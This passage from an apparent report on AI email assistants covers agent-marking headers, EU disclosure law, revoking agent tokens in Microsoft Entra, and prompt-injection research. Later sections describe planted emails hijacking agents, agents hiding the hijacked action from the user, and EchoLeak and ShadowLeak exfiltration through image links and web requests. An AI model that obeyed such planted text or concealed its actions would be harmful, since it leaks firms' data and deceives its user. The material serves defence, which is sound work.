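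Levine (2025), in *Re: Structured Email and AI Agents*, saw little need for special markings. An agent that shares its user's mailbox can read an incoming message, answer it and file it in a folder for handled mail. If the message must contain instructions for the recipient's mail server, he argued, "that's just ordinary mail sorting". Richardson (2025), in the same thread, was more receptive and liked the Attention header.

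The discussion then turned to the old Sender field, and Levine quotes Sobieski as calling it "a pleasant surprise" that the field might cover these uses. The participants still had to settle which address to put in it. One example had Boss Bob in From and "Bob's assistant" in Sender, with the address alice.jones@company.com. Richardson thought this was wrong and proposed "Company Travel Assistant" with the address travel.assistant@company.com. He pointed out that if the assistant shared a person's address, a filter could recognize its mail only by the word "assistant" in the display name.

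Richardson also worried that mail systems might start using Sender for validation, which would limit what senders could put there. Levine replied that the Sender address should accept replies, so that the recipient can choose whether to answer the author or the sender. He had not seen anyone use Sender for validation, and he doubted that DMARC would adopt it, though he knew of suggestions that it should. His opinion on DMARC deserves some weight because he co-edited its 2026 edition.

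This was a conversation among a few people, and the IETF has not ruled on the question. The standard doesn't seem to prevent a firm from putting an assistant in the Sender field. But the field is useful only if the assistant has its own address, which an ordinary app with delegated access does not have. The field also doesn't distinguish an AI system from a human secretary.

### The Agent-of proposal

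A header made for agents could avoid both problems. In *Agent Attribution Header Fields*, Chuang and Gustafsson (2026) propose two fields so that recipients can recognise mail from an agent and find out which humans are responsible for it. Their example is an agent that sends unwanted email, where the recipient may want to ask the responsible person to stop it.

Agent-of contains the email addresses of the humans responsible for the agent, and its presence means a computer agent sent the message. If several people control the agent, the sender can list all of them or use one shared address. An agent that creates another should pass on the information about the responsible humans.

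The Agent-attribution field is for software to read and can describe more complicated arrangements, such as a chain of delegation between agents. It contains JSON, a common text format for structured data, encoded as a string of letters and digits. Its presence also marks the message as coming from an agent. Chuang and Gustafsson do not define the labels that the data should use, and expect a public registry to list them later. If a message has both fields, the receiver should combine the identities they contain.

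Ana's assistant might send the price list from its own account with these headers:

```
From: Purchasing Assistant <purchasing-assistant@firm.example>
To: buyer@outsider.example
Subject: Current price list
Agent-of: ana@firm.example
Agent-attribution: eyJvd25lciI6ImFuYUBmaXJtLmV4YW1wbGUifQ==
```

The last line decodes to a single entry that gives Ana's address as "owner", a label invented for this example. Here it adds nothing to Agent-of, so the sender could leave it out.

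If the assistant sends as Ana, only the From line changes. From and Agent-of then both contain Ana's address, so the recipient can see that an agent sent the message and that Ana is responsible for it. Unlike Sender, the two new fields can reveal an assistant that has no address of its own.

Chuang and Gustafsson leave some doubt about what the mark means. In defining the fields, they treat it as showing that an agent *sent* the message, but in their security notes they call it a claim that the *creator* of the email is an agent. The sender and the creator can differ, since Ana might write a message herself and have her assistant send it, or have the assistant draft a message that she sends by hand. A firm using the fields would have to decide which messages to mark, and other firms might decide differently.

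### How a receiver would check the fields

A spammer could put Ana's address in the Agent-of header and leave her to deal with the complaints. Chuang and Gustafsson try to prevent this with the domain checks that mail servers already use. The sender should sign the fields with DKIM, and a receiver that uses the fields must confirm that the signature is valid and covers them. Before relying on an address in the fields, the receiver must also check that it belongs to the same organisation as the signing domain, using DMARC's looser matching rule. DKIM2, the successor to DKIM that the IETF is developing, should replace DKIM in these checks where it is available.

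If a spammer signed a message as spam.example and named ana@firm.example as the responsible human, the receiver would have to disregard the name because the domains don't match. The same rule could cause trouble for an honest firm if an outside company hosts the assistant's mailbox and signs its mail with the outside company's domain. Ana's address would fail the check, so the mail would also need a signature from firm.example.

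Like DMARC, these checks verify only the domain. A valid signature from firm.example doesn't show that the field should name Ana rather than a colleague. The firm's mail system would have to stop employees from putting someone else's address in the field.

Adding the fields to a message could also take some work. Software that sends through Gmail writes its own headers, and Nylas lets developers add custom ones to mail from its agent mailboxes. Graph appears to accept simple custom headers only if their names begin with "x-", so an assistant that uses it might have to supply a complete message instead. If the assistant has its own account, an Exchange administrator could try a mail-flow rule that adds Agent-of to everything the account sends. This would not work for an assistant that sends unmarked mail as Ana, because no rule can distinguish its messages from hers.

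Whichever method the firm chooses, the provider's DKIM signature must cover the new Agent-of field. Each signature lists the headers it covers, so the firm can check by sending a message to an outside account and looking for Agent-of in that list. If it is not listed, the recipient can still read the field, but a receiving system that follows the proposal must ignore it.

### How far the proposal has got

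Chuang and Gustafsson dated the proposal 19 June 2026, and no later version seems to have appeared. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit and that expires after six months, here on 21 December 2026. They label it experimental and assign it to the Independent Stream, a route for publishing documents without the IETF's endorsement. Both work at Google, but they do not state that Gmail adds or reads the fields.

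A firm can use a header such as Agent-of today without waiting for approval, because Resnick's standard permits optional fields with any name it does not already use. The standard assigns no meaning to the contents of these fields, so other mail systems have no reason to act on them.

An earlier proposal for an authorship header shows why people propose new fields instead of repairing Sender. Some mailing lists had begun replacing the From address on messages they passed on, which hid the original author. *Email Author Header Field* (2021), also experimental, introduced an Author field that lists were not supposed to change. According to the proposal, it might be cleanest to make Sender more reliable and base authentication on it, but small additions to existing standards work better than replacements. Agent-of is another such addition. Existing software can ignore it, which makes it easy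 to introduce but also means it may have no effect.

### What a mark is worth

Chuang and Gustafsson caution that the fields they propose do not imply any trustworthiness, because they are claims by the sender. They say receivers must judge for themselves how useful the information is.

The mark would most help people who receive mail from honest firms. A supplier could sort messages from agents into a separate folder or have a person check any that ask for money. If planted instructions made Ana's assistant send a customer new bank details for an invoice, a notice in the customer's mail program that an AI agent had sent the message might prompt the customer to phone Ana before paying. This works only if ordinary code, not the language model, adds the mark.

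Marking the price list email would achieve almost nothing, because the outsider asked for the file and doesn't care who sent it.

Nothing checks whether a sender has left the mark out. Scammers have no reason to declare their agents, and a recipient cannot tell from a missing mark whether a person wrote the message. Marking could even make unmarked mail more persuasive, because if most honest firms declared their agents, recipients might start to assume that a human wrote everything else.

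The mark could also be false. Ana could add Agent-of to a message she had typed herself and later blame her assistant. The signature would show that her firm's domain had sent the field, but not that its contents were true, so the firm would still need its internal logs to check who wrote the message.

Marking a reply also reveals to a stranger that an agent is answering mail for Ana's firm, and therefore that planted instructions may be worth trying. The field includes the address of a person with control over the agent, who would be a good target for phishing. Chuang and Gustafsson do not discuss these risks in their security notes. A shared address such as agent-contact@firm.example would avoid exposing an individual, but the marking would still reveal that the firm uses an agent.

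Recipients often won't see the Agent-of mark unless their mail programs display it. Chuang and Gustafsson call the mark human-readable, but they don't require mail programs to show it, and most people never open the full headers. The table compares Agent-of with the other ways to tell a recipient about the agent.

| Mark | Does the agent need its own address? | What the recipient sees without opening the headers |
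|---|---|---|
| Sender field, through Send on Behalf | Yes | In Outlook, the agent's name "on behalf of" Ana |
| Agent-of field | No | Probably nothing, until mail programs support it |
| The agent's address in the From field | Yes | A name and address, which may look like a person's |
| A sentence in the message | No | The sentence |

An agent's own address may not tell the recipient that an agent wrote the email. Nylas tells developers that other mail systems cannot distinguish its agent mailboxes from those that humans operate. Microsoft marks agent accounts in the firm's directory, but outsiders cannot see that entry. An address like purchasing-assistant@firm.example gives a hint only because someone chose a descriptive name, and the recipient might still think it belongs to a junior employee.

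A plain sentence, such as "Ana's AI assistant wrote and sent this message", is the only mark in the table that works in every mail program, and it usually stays in the message when somebody forwards it. It can also specify whether Ana read the text first, which Agent-of cannot. It would be harder for filters to recognise, since every firm would phrase it differently. A firm could use both a sentence for people and a header for software.

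### What the law requires

Two duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act could apply to an email assistant. Both fall on the provider, normally the company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. For Ana's assistant, the provider would usually be the vendor, but it could be her firm if the firm built the assistant for its own use.

The provider of an AI system intended to interact directly with people must design it so that they learn clearly, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The provider is exempt if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

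The duty is easiest to apply to an assistant that answers the supplier without Ana's involvement. The supplier is corresponding with an AI system, and a message from Ana's address doesn't make that obvious. If Ana reads and approves each draft, the supplier is arguably still dealing with Ana, using a writing tool. The harder case is an assistant that Ana has allowed to send without asking. A vendor might argue that it intended the assistant to interact only with Ana, but that is hard to maintain if it advertises the product as able to reply to other people. A header alone would probably not satisfy the duty, because few recipients would see it, but a sentence in the message probably would.

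Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output with a machine-readable mark, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The duty does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied. Correcting Ana's spelling would presumably be exempt, but writing a whole reply from a short instruction would not. Agent-of is machine-readable, but it marks the message rather than the text, so the mark is lost when somebody copies the text into another document. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply with this duty. The EU has since amended the Act, so a vendor should check the final date.

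A firm that merely uses a bought assistant has a lighter burden for ordinary correspondence. Article 50 requires users of AI systems to disclose AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, so the requirement doesn't cover a reply to a supplier about delivery dates.

A narrower California law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in the state about the bot's artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law concerns public-facing websites and applications, so it is doubtful whether it covers private email.

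### How recipients react

Chuang and Gustafsson offer no evidence about how people would respond to their fields, so the best available guide is research on other kinds of AI-written text.

Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people how trustworthy Airbnb hosts seemed from their profiles. Participants who believed that AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as those who believed that humans had. Participants who thought they were seeing a mixture trusted hosts less when a profile was labeled as AI-written or they suspected that it was. An inbox is also a mixture, so recipients might trust a message marked as agent-written less than the unmarked ones around it.

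Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments and found that people and organisations that disclosed using AI for various kinds of work received less trust than those that did not.

Neither set of experiments tested messages from an agent to someone who already knows its user. The supplier has dealt with Ana for years and may not mind that an assistant confirms the delivery dates. The loss of trust could also be appropriate if it leads recipients to check surprising requests more carefully. But a sales department that expects fewer replies to marked messages will be reluctant to adopt a voluntary header, and its competitors can gain by leaving the header out.

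## Cutting off the agent without cutting off the user

Once the logs show that the assistant sent the price list, an administrator has to stop it from sending anything else, preferably without interrupting Ana's work. This is harder when the assistant works through her account, because some of the quickest controls apply to everything that uses the account.

### Withdrawing an ordinary app's access

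If the assistant is an ordinary app with delegated access, the administrator has to remove both the consent in the directory and the app's refresh token. The consent lets Entra issue the app tokens for Mail.Send. The refresh token lasts longer than an access token, and the app exchanges it for a new access token when the old one expires.

Withdrawing the consent first makes sense. If the administrator only invalidated the refresh token, the assistant would ask Ana to sign in again, and she could restore its access in seconds because the consent would still be in place. But if a single consent covers the whole firm, withdrawing it removes the assistant for everyone.

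The administrator then invalidates the refresh tokens with the "Revoke session" button on Ana's profile page or a PowerShell command. According to Microsoft, the command revokes all of a user's refresh tokens. These include Outlook's and Teams' tokens, so Ana has to sign in again everywhere. GitHub used to have the same problem. Its *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announced that administrators can now revoke one type of credential, such as the tokens of connected apps, without affecting a user's other credentials.

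Resetting Ana's password is a poor substitute for these steps. The assistant never had the password, and a reset leaves in place the consent that lets the assistant use her account. A reset can make Microsoft's mail service reject some, but not all, of the tokens that Entra has already issued for Ana's account. Microsoft lists resetting a password and revoking refresh tokens as separate events, so an administrator who wants the refresh tokens gone should revoke them explicitly. A reset is the right response if someone may have stolen the password.

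Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that an administrator can also mark an app as compromised and use a conditional access policy to block apps with that mark. Microsoft limits such policies to apps that the firm has registered in its own tenant, so they would not block a mail assistant from an outside vendor.

If the assistant works through Ana's browser, there is no consent to withdraw, so someone has to stop the software itself. If the browser runs on a vendor's computer, revoking Ana's sessions would also help.

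### Why tokens keep working

None of these steps necessarily stops the assistant at once, because it still has its current access token. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the German security company ERNW, explains that a service normally checks a token without contacting Entra. It verifies the signature, then reads the expiry time and permissions from the token. The service will therefore accept a token that includes Mail.Send even if the administrator withdrew consent a minute ago. Microsoft's default lifetime for an access token is one hour, and ERNW gives a usual range of 60 to 90 minutes.

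Microsoft tried issuing shorter-lived tokens, but found that they made services less reliable without eliminating the risk. It now uses continuous access evaluation (CAE), in which Entra notifies a service when something important happens to a user's account. The service can then reject a token that has not expired. Entra sends these notices when:

- somebody disables or deletes the account
- somebody changes or resets its password
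- somebody turns on multi-factor authentication for the user
- an administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens
- Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high-risk

Withdrawing an app's consent is not on the list. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a test in which an app's existing token still worked with Microsoft Graph after the app's service principal was deleted. The token eventually stopped working when the user was blocked. Microsoft may have changed this since, but an administrator who only withdraws consent should assume the current token still works.

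The app also has to opt in, because Entra issues CAE tokens only to apps that declare they can handle a rejection, according to Microsoft's *Claims challenges, claims requests and client capabilities*. ERNW found that even Microsoft's own apps regularly request ordinary tokens from services that support CAE. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that a search of 30 days of sign-ins in a small tenant found CAE tokens only for SharePoint and two Microsoft 365 portals. Ana's firm can filter its sign-in log by "Is CAE Token" to see whether the assistant uses them.

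CAE can also make matters worse, because tokens under it can last up to 28 hours. Microsoft reasons that the expiry time matters less because a service will reject the token when something goes wrong. But if the administrator only withdraws consent, Entra may not notify the service, and the assistant could keep its access until the next day. The firm can reduce this risk in advance with a conditional access policy that sets how often users must sign in. ERNW confirmed that any such setting brings the token lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes.

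When a listed event occurs, Microsoft says the service may take up to 15 minutes to react. ERNW tested each combination of service and event three times, sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused one. Exchange Online often took up to five minutes, and Graph took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes. ERNW cautions that three measurements are too few for precise figures. Most mail assistants send through Graph, so they are subject to its unpredictable delays.

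### Disabling an agent identity, its account or its blueprint

If the assistant has its own identity, the administrator can stop it without touching Ana's account. As described in Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, the administrator opens the list of agent identities in the Entra admin center, selects the agent and chooses Disable. This requires at least the Agent ID Administrator role. The agent identity can then no longer get new tokens, but its directory entry stays in place for the investigation.

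Disabling the agent identity should also stop its agent account, which Microsoft says cannot authenticate on its own. But if the administrator disables only the account, the agent can no longer send from its own mailbox, while its identity could still send from Ana's through the on-behalf-of flow.

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the agent account | Mail from the agent's own mailbox | The agent identity, alone or on behalf of a user |
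| Disable the agent identity | The agent in all three flows | Other agents from the same blueprint |
| Disable the blueprint | All agents made from the blueprint | Agents from other blueprints |

Disabling an agent is a better first response than deleting it. If the administrator deletes the blueprint, Entra removes all of its agent identities and their accounts, but Microsoft warns that this clean-up can happen hours or days later. The firm can restore deleted entries for 30 days, but after the clean-up, restoring the blueprint's principal does not bring the agents back. A firm with 40 purchasing assistants would have to restore all 40 identities one by one. Deletion was also less convenient as of July 2026, when Datadog Security Labs, a monitoring company's research group, reported that it required calls to Microsoft Graph.

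An administrator who doesn't know which agent is responsible can block all of them with conditional access policies. A policy that blocks every agent identity does not cover agents acting for users. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains that the user is the subject of an on-behalf-of token, so a policy for these agents has to name users and select agents as the blocked resources. Microsoft's template covers all users and all agents. An administrator could presumably narrow it to Ana, who would then lose access to her agents but keep Outlook.

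The templates start in report-only mode, which records what a policy would have done but blocks nothing, so the administrator has to remember to switch them on in an emergency. These policies also cannot target a single agent account, because Microsoft's only option is "all agents acting as users".

It is unclear whether a service would reject an agent's existing token before it expires. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes a version of CAE for software that works without a signed-in user. It responds when an administrator disables or deletes a service principal. However, it supports only requests to Graph from a firm's own apps whose developers have opted in. An agent identity is a kind of service principal, but the document doesn't mention agents. Microsoft also doesn't say whether the notices about user accounts work for agent accounts. With an on-behalf-of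 token, revoking Ana's sessions might help, because she is the token's subject, but she would have to sign in again.

Short token lifetimes may matter more than rechecking. But the ten-minute access token in the Compass Security demonstration was for an agent identity working alone, so tokens for agent accounts may last longer.

### Ana's morning under two arrangements

Suppose the assistant gets an access token at 10:11 that lasts an hour. It sends the price list to an outsider at 10:14. Still following the instructions the supplier planted, it then writes to another outsider every two minutes. The administrator acts at 10:41, and by then the assistant has sent 14 messages.

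If the assistant is an ordinary app that sends as Ana, the administrator withdraws its consent and revokes her sessions. If the services don't recheck the token, it still works until 11:11 and the assistant can send another 15 messages. With a 90-minute token, the assistant could send 30. If Graph does recheck the token but takes the full 15 minutes that Microsoft allows for, the assistant can send up to eight. Because her sessions were revoked, Ana also has to sign in again on her computer and phone.

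If the assistant has its own account and mailbox, the administrator can disable its agent identity without interrupting Ana's own email. With a one-hour token and no rechecking, 15 messages again leave after the identity is disabled. With ten-minute tokens, at most five can. Ana may not know which suppliers the assistant was dealing with, and because their messages are in its mailbox, someone has to give her access.

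| Step at 10:41 | Messages that can still leave | What Ana loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary app: withdraw consent only | 15, or 825 if the token lasts 28 hours | The assistant |
| Ordinary app: withdraw consent and revoke her sessions | 15 without rechecking, up to 8 with it | The assistant, and she has to sign in again |
| Ordinary app: disable her account | 15 without rechecking, up to 8 with it | The assistant and all her own access |
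| Agent account: disable the agent identity | 15 with a one-hour token, up to 5 with a ten-minute one | The assistant |

Disabling Ana's account affects her even after the emergency is over. Microsoft says Exchange Online typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to recognise a re-enabled account, and SharePoint and Teams take about 15.

Giving the agent its own identity therefore does not guarantee a faster stop, but it lets Ana keep working, which is the clearer advantage. It also lets the administrator block mail sent with a token that is still valid, because a mail-flow rule can reject everything from the agent's address. The same rule on Ana's address would block her own mail. Exchange may take some time to apply a new rule, so the administrator should disable the agent identity first.

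The assistant may also have work in progress elsewhere. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent can continue a task after the agent that delegated it has changed its plan, and that a message can stay queued after its approval no longer applies. If Ana's assistant had passed the mailing to a second agent that had its own token, disabling the assistant would not stop the second agent. The administrator should look for such agents and for scheduled tasks.

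### When disabling one agent is not enough

In the example, planted text hijacked one assistant, and nobody stole anything from the firm's identity system. The language model normally doesn't receive the blueprint's credential, so disabling the assistant's agent identity should be enough. The administrator should still check whether other assistants read the same email.

However, somebody who has the blueprint's credential can switch to another agent identity when the administrator disables one. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant.

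They could also create a new agent identity, which would receive any inheritable permissions approved for the blueprint. Conditional access does not cover this step, because Microsoft exempts a blueprint when it requests a token to create agents. It does cover the new agent's token requests, so a policy that blocks the blueprint's agents should also block any created later.

If the administrator suspects that the credential has leaked, it is safer to disable the blueprint, even though the whole purchasing department loses its assistants for a while. Before enabling it again, the administrator should remove every credential that nobody can account for, because replacing only the original one would not help if an intruder had added a second. Entra's audit log records new credentials under "Update application – Certificates and secrets management".

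If the blueprint belongs to a vendor, the firm can disable the vendor's agents in its own directory, but has to rely on the vendor to replace the credentials. Datadog advises firms to ask whether they can create a local copy of the blueprint instead. A firm could also reduce the damage from a leak by using a separate blueprint for agents with access to confidential files.

### Who can change a blueprint

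Compass tested who has this kind of control. It tried 14 actions, such as adding a credential or an owner, with six administrator roles, 24 Graph permissions, and the positions of owner and sponsor. Of roughly 460 tests, 60 succeeded. The low success rate is only partly reassuring, because many of the permissions had little to do with the action being tested, and an intruder needs only one way to add a credential.

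A blueprint's owners could perform every tested action on it, and so could anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role. Some Graph permissions also allowed changes to credentials, so software can make those changes too. Sponsors could do nothing technical except add other sponsors.

Two senior roles that manage ordinary apps, Application Administrator and Cloud Application Administrator, could not control the agent entries. This limits who can take over an agent, but during an incident the person who normally deals with a misbehaving app may be unable to disable Ana's assistant. Somebody on call therefore needs the Agent ID Administrator role or a quick way to get it.

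### Agents whose owner has left

Delegated access makes one kind of revocation nearly automatic. If Ana leaves and the firm disables her account, her assistant can no longer renew its access, though its current token may work a little longer. Nobody has to remember to shut off the assistant separately.

An agent identity does not stop in the same way, because it depends on its blueprint rather than on an employee. If the assistant's owner leaves, the blueprint's credentials still work and the assistant can keep answering suppliers. If its sponsor has also left, there may be nobody who knows whether the firm still needs the agent.

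A departing owner is also a security risk because they may have copied a secret string from the blueprint. Disabling the owner's account does not invalidate that string, so the firm should replace it. Using federated credentials instead would reduce this risk.

Firms can add a question about agents to their procedure for departing staff and name a new owner and sponsor before the old ones leave. EntraFalcon, a free tool from Compass, can help find agents that have already been forgotten by checking for inactive agent identities and accounts. An inactive agent is a good candidate for disabling, and any complaint afterward would identify someone who uses it.

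### Mail that has already gone

Revocation stops future messages but cannot recover the price list. Once the outsider's mail server has accepted the message, the copy is on a system the firm does not control. Outlook's recall command works on mail inside an organisation, so the firm should not expect it to remove anything from an outsider's mailbox. Messages that Exchange accepted just before the revocation may also still go out, because Exchange no longer needs the assistant's token to send them.

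The firm can only deal with the consequences. It might treat the prices as public and warn its sales staff. If the assistant had sent customers new bank details, the firm would need to phone those customers quickly, using the list of recipients in its logs.

A delay before sending would give the administrator time to stop messages. With an agent account, a mail-flow rule could redirect the agent's external mail to a reviewer, who would release harmless replies and hold the rest. A half-hour wait for review would let the administrator catch most of the messages in the example, including the price list. But suppliers would also wait half an hour for every answer about a delivery date, so the firm might delay only messages to addresses it has never written to before.

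## What a separate identity does not prevent

Even if Ana's firm gives her assistant its own account, bars it from writing to unknown outsiders, and can disable it quickly, the supplier's email can still hijack the assistant. The price list can also leak by routes that these controls don't cover, some of which don't involve sending email.

### The hijack still works

Authentication shows the mail service which account is making a request, but not whose instructions led to it. When a hijacked assistant asks to send the price list, its token is genuine, its permission to send is valid, and the log correctly names the agent. Zhou and Zhang divide the control of agents into establishing who is acting, limiting what that party may do, and governing where the data it has read may go. A separate identity establishes who is acting and makes the agent's actions easier to limit, but it does much less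 to control where the data goes.

Zhou and Zhang also argue that information an agent finds while working can inform its decisions without giving it any authority. The assistant can use the supplier's email to learn that a delivery will be late, but not as authorisation to send out a file. Language models don't reliably follow this distinction, and several research groups have measured how often they fail.

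Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, tested attacks on agents that read and send email, and have since updated the study with newer models. The attacker knows only the victim's email address and can only send email to it. They built agents with four developer toolkits, ran them on six language models, and sent them attack emails with four kinds of goal. For the goal closest to Ana's case, they put invented billing emails in the mailbox and counted an attack as successful only if the attacker received the right one. This happened in 92 of 120 trials.

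Across all four goals, which included sending phishing messages and deleting mail, 353 of 480 trials succeeded, or about 74 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest success rate at 57.5 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the highest at 85 per cent. Simple planted commands worked in only 5 to 8 per cent of trials, whereas the successful emails made the harmful step look like a necessary part of looking after the mailbox.

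Wu and colleagues then tried to steal data through 63 real email applications found on the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face. They hijacked all 63, in fewer than two attempts on average. The result may not hold for Copilot or ChatGPT, whose makers add their own protections, but it shows how little protection many smaller products have.

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) found much lower success rates with less specialised attacks. They ran OpenClaw, an agent people can set up on their own machines, on a real server with a live Gmail test account. Each of five models received 50 planted emails meant to make the agent do things such as forward a summary of the inbox to an outsider. The attacks succeeded once with Claude Opus 4.6 and ten times with GPT-5.3-Codex, with the other three models in between.

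These studies don't give the probability that the next planted email will hijack Ana's assistant. The rate depends on the model, the software around it and the attacker's effort, and the two teams' tests differed in all three.

The most hopeful evidence comes from newer models. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on professional tasks in simulated workplaces, with instructions planted in files, emails, chats and calendar entries. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 followed none of the 30 planted instructions in the simplest type of attack, and Claude Opus 5 followed two. Some other current models did far worse, and GLM 5.3 Flash followed 20.

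However, GPT-6 Astra did badly when the user's own request pointed to something the attacker controlled. In one set of 15 tests, the user asked it to run a helper program that the attacker had secretly replaced, and it carried out the attack every time. These tests involved programs rather than emails, but Ana could make a similar mistake by telling her assistant to do whatever the supplier asks, which would give it permission to follow the supplier's text.

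Models are also worse at resisting planted instructions that resemble the task. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, on tasks such as answering questions from documents. With up to three attempts per task, attacks with a fixed, standard goal succeeded in 3.2 per cent of cases, while attacks aimed at producing an answer that looked right but contained an error succeeded in 36.7 per cent. An assistant that wrote a normal reply to a customer but changed the bank details would be making this kind of error.

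Even if a malicious email rarely works, an attacker can send many. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each email had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who sent 100 would have about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one wording will probably resist similar ones. The contestants could also see the agent's conversation before they wrote their attacks, which real attackers usually can't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for this type of attack, not as an estimate of how often it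 happens.

Ana may not notice a successful attack. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) distinguishes hijacks that the agent mentions in its final answer from those it does not. In the hidden cases, the agent carries out the planted instruction and then returns to the user's task. Most scenarios in the Gray Swan competition required this kind of concealment. Ana could get an accurate summary of her morning's mail after the agent had already sent the price list to the outsider.

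A separate identity can still limit the damage if an agent is hijacked, but how much depends on what the agent can read and where it can send that information.

### Leaks to people the agent may write to

A rule that limits the assistant to approved recipients still lets it send them anything it can read. In the example, the planted lines arrived in an email from an approved supplier. If someone has broken into that supplier's mailbox, they could use the planted lines to request the price list by reply. The rule would allow that reply because it goes to an approved domain.

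Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to open a document does not include permission to send it. In their view, a system that releases information should check the content, the recipient and any required approval together. A rule that lists approved domains checks only the recipient.

Colleagues are also permitted recipients, and agents seem to be less careful with them. In APEX-Harm, the attacker is an insider who can add files to a workspace that the agent also uses. Yang et al. found that agents often refused to disclose protected information by email or through an outside link, but were much more willing to put a passphrase in a shared folder or confidential details in a calendar event, where a colleague without permission could read them. The agents treated this as normal work. Some questioned the planted instruction but then accepted a task-related excuse for it.

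Yang and colleagues ran each attack only once per model and drew their 15 underlying tasks from banking, law and consulting, so the exact rates could differ in a purchasing department. The general problem should still worry Ana's firm, because saving the price list to a shared folder doesn't send a message, so no mail-flow rule applies.

A data loss prevention rule could block the price list for any recipient, but it may miss prices that the language model has rewritten as a few sentences. The firm can test this by having the assistant summarise a fake price list in a message to a test address on the approved list.

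### The agent still needs Ana's information

An assistant has to read an order to answer questions about it. Giving the assistant its own account can keep this access narrow at first, because the assistant can then open only what people have shared with that account.

The advantage of a separate identity can disappear over time. In its guidance on what agents in Agent 365 can read, Microsoft says an agent acting for a user has access only for the duration of the request, while an agent with its own account has "persistent, accumulative" access. Each file shared with the account adds to what the agent can use, and that access remains after the task is finished unless somebody removes it.

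Suppose a purchasing department shares one assistant. Ana gives it access to the price list, and a colleague forwards it an email about a customer's unpaid bills. Another colleague then asks the assistant about that customer and gets an answer based on both, though he was never allowed to see either. Microsoft warns that anyone who can interact with such an agent may receive answers based on its full access unless guardrails are in place. An attacker who hijacks the assistant could reach what several people have shared with it, including files that Ana cannot open.

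A separate account may therefore give an agent more or less access than its user has. An account that one person uses for one kind of work will probably have less, but one that 40 people have shared files with for a year could easily have access to more of the firm's sensitive material than any one of them. The firm can find out for a particular agent by listing everything its account can open and comparing the list with what its users can open.

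Microsoft has a partial technical solution for some of its own agents. Its Sales Development Agent, for example, uses software outside the language model to filter out unrelated or sensitive deals before the model receives them, so it can't reveal them to a customer. But Microsoft says Agent 365 does not control the internal behaviour of agents, and for agents from other companies it provides information such as sensitivity labels without enforcing their use. An administrator can block an agent that doesn't support the required controls.

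Microsoft sensibly advises new users of these agents to start with content that is public or not sensitive, but an assistant with no access to confidential prices would be of limited use to a buyer. A firm could instead give each buyer a separate agent and remove its access to files when an order closes.

### Data can leave without an email

Researchers have shown two ways to get data out of an assistant without making it send any mail.

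*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security discovered. The attacker sends an employee an email with planted instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question that involves sensitive information, Copilot reads the attacker's email along with the other material and follows its instructions by including an image in the answer. The image's web address contains the sensitive data. The employee's program automatically tries to load the image, which sends the address to a server where the attacker can read it. The employee does not have to click on anything.

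The attack got past Copilot's existing defences, which included a filter for planted instructions, the removal of some outside links from its answers, and limits on which sites its window could load content from. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no attacks on customers.

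ShadowLeak was an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature for longer research tasks that can read a connected Gmail account. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and then visit a web address that included it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. Because the request came from the agent's servers, a firm's computers and browsers might have no record of it.

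The only email in either case was the one the attacker sent. A mail-flow rule that looks for the agent's address in the From field would have had no message to examine, and the mail log would have had no record of the agent sending one. Withholding permission to send mail would not have helped, since neither attack needed it. If Ana's assistant can read her mail and load web pages, it could leak the price list in the same way with read-only access to her mailbox.

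Microsoft closed the route that EchoLeak used, but an agent remains a possible target for this kind of attack if it reads outside text, can open confidential data and can cause a request to an outside server. The firm can test its own assistant by sending it an email that asks it to load an image from a server the firm controls, then checking that server's records for the request. If no request appears, that is only moderately reassuring, because an attacker might find better wording. It is safer to stop the assistant from contacting servers it doesn't need.

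A separate account can still limit the damage from these attacks if it can open only a few files, because an attacker then has less to steal, however the data leaves.

### The agent's address is a new way in

An agent with its own mailbox can receive email from anyone who knows or guesses the address. An address like purchasing-assistant@firm.example is easy to guess, and an attacker who sees it, or an Agent-of mark, may think planted instructions are worth trying.

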